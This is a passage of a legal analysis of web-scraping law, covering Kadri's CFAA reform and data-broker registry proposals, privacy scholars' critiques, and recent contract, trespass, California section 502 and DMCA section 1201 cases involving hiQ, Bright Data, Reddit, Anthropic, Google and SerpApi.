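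Kadri would have Congress identify the harms that come from collecting and using personal data, including data on public websites, and regulate those harms directly. Ohm would instead leave it to platforms to sue Clearview under the CFAA. Kadri's law would also cover the platforms. Facebook once asked people for their email passwords, supposedly to verify their accounts, then gathered contacts from about 1.5 million users and used them to improve its advertising. When Kadri wrote, Facebook appeared to have faced no legal consequences. He also warns Congress not to write rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply.

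This approach fits the problem better than Ohm's, because a person's protection from facial recognition would not depend on whether a platform chose to sue. But it is the least developed of the three proposals. Kadri calls one 2019 privacy bill promising but does not specify which uses of scraped data should be illegal.

Privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog agree with Kadri that companies often use privacy as a pretext in scraping lawsuits, but they are much more hostile to scraping itself. Privacy laws generally require some combination of notice, consent, a stated purpose and limits on how long a company keeps data, and Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all of these principles. They also reject "publicly available" as a justification. The phrase can describe information that is widely known, or a record that officials have designated as public, but often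 it just means "not private", which assumes the conclusion. Kadri's social-structure test partly resembles their view because it considers context as well as technology, but it still sorts websites into two kinds.

Solove and Hartzog also think the law should intervene earlier, often when someone scrapes the data, because later uses are hard to control. A scraper would need a legitimate basis, and the law would favor scraping in the public interest. They oppose a general ban, which would damage search engines, journalism and research. But they would require platforms to defend against scraping as part of their duty to keep data secure. That could give platforms a respectable reason to block the researchers Kadri wants to protect, unless the public-interest rule was strong enough to prevent it.

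Existing laws have had mixed success against Clearview. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects biometric data. The settlement restricted Clearview's dealings with private companies, but Solove and Hartzog think it barely affected a business that mostly serves the police. France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million. Many American state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, so a federal law modeled on them would leave much of the gap that worries Kadri.

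### Data brokers

Kadri has since worked out a detailed version of the privacy proposal for one industry, data brokers, which compile and sell profiles of people. Brokers get some of their information from public websites, so his change to the CFAA could make part of their business legally safer.

In *Brokered Abuse*, excerpted in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kadri describes how a stalker, Liam Youens, paid a broker $109 for Amy Boyer's work address and then shot and killed her there. Kadri concedes that brokers can be useful. Journalists consult them, and someone might learn from one that an acquaintance has a restraining order. But a person in hiding has to ask each broker separately to remove her details, then keep checking that they haven't reappeared.

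*Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler 2026) proposes a system in which a victim of abuse could make a single request that binds every broker. *Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma 2025) describes how it would work. Brokers would check a central registry at least once a day and delete a registered person's data within 24 hours. California's Delete Act also creates a single request system, but it gives brokers up to 45 days. The plan would cover details that reveal a person's location indirectly, such as a spouse's name or a school pickup point, and brokers could not resell any of the covered data.

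Brokers reply that the First Amendment protects their right to compile and sell facts from public sources. This closely resembles the opening premise of *Platforms as Blackacres*. Sharma and colleagues question whether selling these profiles is protected speech. If it is, they say, courts should treat it as commercial speech, which receives less protection. They also argue that a law limited to abuse victims would survive even the strictest constitutional review.

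Kadri's two positions are consistent, because he objects to platforms having unlimited discretion over public information, and the registry would apply a published rule for a specific purpose. Still, a constitutional right to gather public information would make broad privacy laws harder to defend. He and his co-authors limited their proposal to victims of stalking and domestic abuse partly to avoid constitutional challenges. In 2025 Adler and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider opening the registry to anyone who wants protection. That would help many more people, but it would weaken the argument that the law is narrow enough to survive a constitutional challenge.

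## Other ways platforms can restrict data collection

hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA, and then lost the lawsuit anyway because of a contract. Platforms now often sue scrapers under contract law, copyright law, state computer-crime statutes or an old tort called trespass to chattels. They also put technical barriers in front of their pages, which they can do without going to court.

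### Contract

A platform suing for breach of contract has to prove that the scraper agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. It can win money and sometimes an injunction, but breach of contract is not a crime. Because the loss is often hard to measure, X's terms have set damages since November 2024 at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day.

Agreement to a site's terms is easiest to prove when someone opens an account and clicks a button accepting them. A link at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence because a visitor may not have noticed it. But courts can treat continued use as acceptance once the visitor knows the terms. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each answer came with a notice restricting its use. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that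 Verio accepted the terms by continuing its queries after seeing the notices, like someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day after seeing the price.

LinkedIn had an easier case because hiQ had accepted the user agreement when it advertised on LinkedIn and opened a company page there. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that the agreement prohibited scraping. hiQ had also paid contractors to open fake accounts and collect information that only logged-in members could see. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, Chen ruled for LinkedIn without a trial only on the fake accounts. hiQ could still have argued to a jury that LinkedIn had given up its objection to the scraping by tolerating it for years.

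The trial never took place. On December 6, 2022, LinkedIn obtained a consent judgment that permanently barred hiQ from scraping its site and required hiQ to pay $500,000 and destroy its scraped data and the software behind it. The judgment binds only the two companies, although LinkedIn called it an "important legal precedent". Farella Braun + Martel point out that it also left the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA in place.

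Chen limited contract claims in Meta v. Bright Data (2024). Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, had accepted Meta's terms by opening Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta had no evidence that it was logged in when it scraped. Chen read the terms as rules for people using their accounts, so a logged-out scraper is in the same position as any other logged-out visitor, even if it has an account. He also rejected Meta's argument that the ban on scraping still applied after Bright Data closed its accounts. A platform can write a ban that covers logged-out visitors, but it must show that those visitors agreed to it.

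In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same court, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data, holding that federal copyright law preempted X's state-law claim to stop Bright Data from copying and selling public posts. X's terms let users keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, so users can still license the same posts to others. Congress gave authors control over copying and limited it with exceptions such as fair use, and X was trying to use state law to get similar control without those limits. Alsup dismissed the complaint but let X ask for permission to file a new one. The Second Circuit had reached a similar result in 2022 against Genius, a website that had sued Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, which Genius did not own.

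Reddit has had more success so far against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped users' posts to train Claude. Its five claims include breach of contract and trespass to chattels, but not copyright infringement. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the lawyer Vivek Jayaram attributes that choice to copyright claims being harder to prove.

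Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copying. Under the Copyright Act, a state claim about copyrightable material survives only if it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found such an element in all five claims and sent the case back to state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that she relied on the parts of Reddit's user agreement that restrict methods of access and prohibit conduct that impairs Reddit's systems.

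Her order supports Reddit less than it appears to. It states that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but Rijo notes that this statement rests on allegations Anthropic had not yet had to answer (*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, 2026). Federal judges must also send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction. Anthropic raised preemption again there, and the two sides argued the issue for nearly two hours on August 12, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

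A federal judge in Manhattan was less receptive in another Reddit case, against the search-data company SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because both were essentially about unauthorized copying. Reddit had alleged that the companies got around a technical barrier, but the judge did not think this changed the nature of its claims. The rulings are hard to reconcile completely, but platforms generally have a better chance of avoiding preemption when they complain about how a scraper got in than about what it copied.

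### Trespass to chattels and state computer-crime law

Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a California federal court ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. These made up less than two percent of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried about what would happen if other companies did the same.

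The California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel's computers handled the messages without trouble, but the company complained about the time its staff spent reading and discussing them. The court held, by four votes to three, that lost staff time was not enough and that the owner has to show that the defendant damaged the computer system or impaired its functioning, or threatened to.

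A platform suing a scraper therefore needs evidence of harm, such as slower pages or the cost of extra servers. Alsup dismissed X's trespass claim because the company had not plausibly alleged such harm. Reddit may have the same difficulty against Anthropic. Rijo reports that Thompson's order cites an alleged 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots, which is very few for a site with more than 100 million users a day. A platform that proves harm can recover damages and ask for an injunction.

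California Penal Code section 502, the state's counterpart to the CFAA, applies to a person who knowingly "accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". It is broader than the CFAA in that it can cover someone who has permission to access data but not to take, copy, or use it, so a valid login is not a complete defense.

The Ninth Circuit relied on this difference in United States v. Christensen (2015), which involved a police officer who had searched confidential databases for a private investigator. The court held that section 502 requires knowing access, not unauthorized access. Someone in Nathan Van Buren's position might therefore not violate the CFAA but still be guilty under California law. A company can also sue under section 502 for any amount of damage or loss, without meeting the CFAA's $5,000 minimum, and if it wins, the court can order the defendant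 to pay its legal fees.

It is less clear how section 502 applies to public web pages. A platform could argue that its terms deny permission to copy the pages. But a court that agreed with the Ninth Circuit in hiQ could answer that publishing a page gives everyone permission to read and copy the facts on it.

### Copyright and technical protection measures

A platform can sue for copyright infringement only if it owns the copyright or holds an exclusive license. Most social media companies have neither for their users' posts. They need only a non-exclusive license to display the posts, and they benefit from leaving ownership with users. Alsup observed that X wanted to keep the legal protection platforms receive for material their users publish while also excluding others as a copyright owner could. Copyright also does not cover facts, such as the job titles hiQ collected, and fair use allows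 some copying of protected text.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) offers platforms a way around the ownership problem, because anyone injured by a violation can sue, not just the copyright owner. The section prohibits bypassing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act, so a million violations would cost at least $200 million. Willful violations for profit are also a crime.

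Google and Reddit have both used section 1201 against SerpApi, which runs automated searches on Google and sells the results. Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to block such searches. SearchGuard challenges an unfamiliar browser by sending it a small program to run, which an ordinary browser does without the user noticing. According to Google, SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones and shares one browser's solution to the challenge with browsers that never solved it.

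Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit in July 2026. As PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains, she permanently rejected the claims about results pages that contained nothing copyrighted. The claims about pages with copyrighted material, such as licensed images, failed because section 1201 requires a protective measure to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not described any license that gave it this authority.

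In August, Google filed a new complaint that relied on agreements with Reddit and two unnamed companies. SerpApi (2026) objected in its motion to dismiss that Google neither quoted nor disclosed these agreements. The judge dismissed that complaint too, on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. The judge gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint again, after which the dismissal would become permanent.

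Reddit had more success in Manhattan, where a judge allowed most of its section 1201 claims against SerpApi and Perplexity to proceed. Its complaint also concerned SearchGuard, because it accused them of taking pieces of Reddit posts from Google's results. Unlike Google, Reddit described specific terms in its agreement with Google, including requirements to protect Reddit's content from unauthorized access. The judge rejected the argument that a barrier cannot control access if any human can read the same page. Loeb & Loeb quote the judge's comparison with a facial recognition lock that opens the door of a home for residents but not for visitors.

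If other courts agree, scrapers could lose much of what they gained from hiQ. The Ninth Circuit thought a public web page had no gate. Under the Manhattan judge's reasoning, a platform can leave a page open to every human reader, add a test that stops bots, and sue anyone who gets past it. The comparison with a home is also questionable, since a home is open to only a few people and SearchGuard is meant to let in everyone who isn't a bot.

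The ruling has limits, because Reddit still has to prove its allegations and section 1201 does not help a platform whose pages contain only facts. Section 1201 also may not protect a platform that only asks crawlers to stay away. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt file. According to Search Engine Journal, he held that Ziff Davis had not plausibly alleged that the file effectively controls access.

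### Technical barriers and paid access

Platforms can also make scraping harder without suing anyone. A rate limit caps how many pages a visitor can load in a given time, and an IP block refuses connections from particular addresses. Scrapers can get around both by spreading their requests over many addresses, but this costs money.

In September 2025, Google made data collection harder by no longer letting people load 100 search results at once. Companies that track search rankings had to send ten requests instead of one. PPC Land reports that Semrush, a large provider of such tools, confirmed that the cost of a full analysis rose tenfold. A competitor, DataForSEO, found a workaround that cut costs by 80 percent, but Google blocked it within five days. Kadri would allow such technical barriers, but an academic with a small grant will probably give up long before a company like SerpApi does.

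A login wall also strengthens the platform's legal position. Visitors who open an account accept the terms, so they can't use Bright Data's defense that they were logged out. Power Ventures and Ryanair v. Booking suggest that the CFAA may apply again, though Kadri would not have it apply to sites where anyone can get an account.

But a login wall also has drawbacks for the platform. Search engines can't show people what is behind it, and casual readers may leave when a link leads to a registration form. Kadri thought in 2021 that annoyed users might also move to competitors.

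Platforms have since gained a stronger reason to restrict access, because AI companies will pay for large collections of human writing. Reddit has licensed its content for use in AI tools from Google and OpenAI. In the SerpApi case, Reddit argued that Perplexity had no reason to buy a license while it could get the posts through a scraper, and the judge accepted this as a plausible injury. Paid access gives outsiders a lawful way to get data, but the platform chooses its customers and can refuse a researcher who might embarrass it.

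### What Kadri's proposals would change

Kadri saw in 2021 that narrowing the CFAA would not be enough. He noted that the Ninth Circuit's first hiQ opinion had mentioned trespass to chattels as a possible alternative, and he cited Eric Goldman's argument that Congress should also preempt similar state laws. But Kadri called for overriding other laws in his interoperability proposal, not in his proposed amendment on public websites.

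Under Kadri's proposal, services like Gobo and Power Ventures, which act for a platform's users, would gain protection from the CFAA, the DMCA and trespass to chattels. His phrase "other legal regimes" may be broad enough to cover contract claims too, although he does not list them. He cites a more explicit proposal by the writer Cory Doctorow for an absolute defense that would also cover violations of terms of service.

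hiQ and SerpApi are in a different position because they copy public pages for their own customers. Kadri's amendment would protect them from the CFAA, but platforms could still sue them for breach of contract, trespass to chattels or a violation of section 1201. Section 502 is harder to place. Kadri sometimes describes his amendment as limiting "cyber-trespass laws" in general, but amending the CFAA would not displace a California statute unless Congress said so. His First Amendment argument would fill that gap if courts accepted it.

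Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to cut back more of these rights. *The Platform-Property Paradox* (Guggenberger, 2026) cites both of Kadri's articles as work focused on the CFAA. It treats anti-hacking law as part of a larger system that also includes contracts, intellectual property, privacy law and the rule that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. He argues that these laws enclose digital networks much as English law once enclosed common meadows.

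Guggenberger's explanation starts with network effects, which make a network more valuable as more people join. The law lets a platform keep that value for itself by deciding who may connect. Economists usually praise property for making owners bear the costs and enjoy the benefits of what they do. He thinks property does this so well for platforms that a few companies come to dominate. Property then fails at two of its other purposes, dividing the economy into manageable parts and protecting people's freedom. He blames the design of property rights for much of the concentration that others attribute to technology, and he would limit those rights and expand the digital commons.

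The recent cases partly support him. LinkedIn lost on the CFAA and won on contract, so narrowing one right may lead platforms to rely on another. But the rights can also conflict. X's contract claim failed under copyright law because X did not own its users' posts.

Guggenberger's theory also explains the case for interoperability better than the case for scraping. hiQ wanted facts from LinkedIn profiles, and letting it copy them did not make leaving LinkedIn easier for members.
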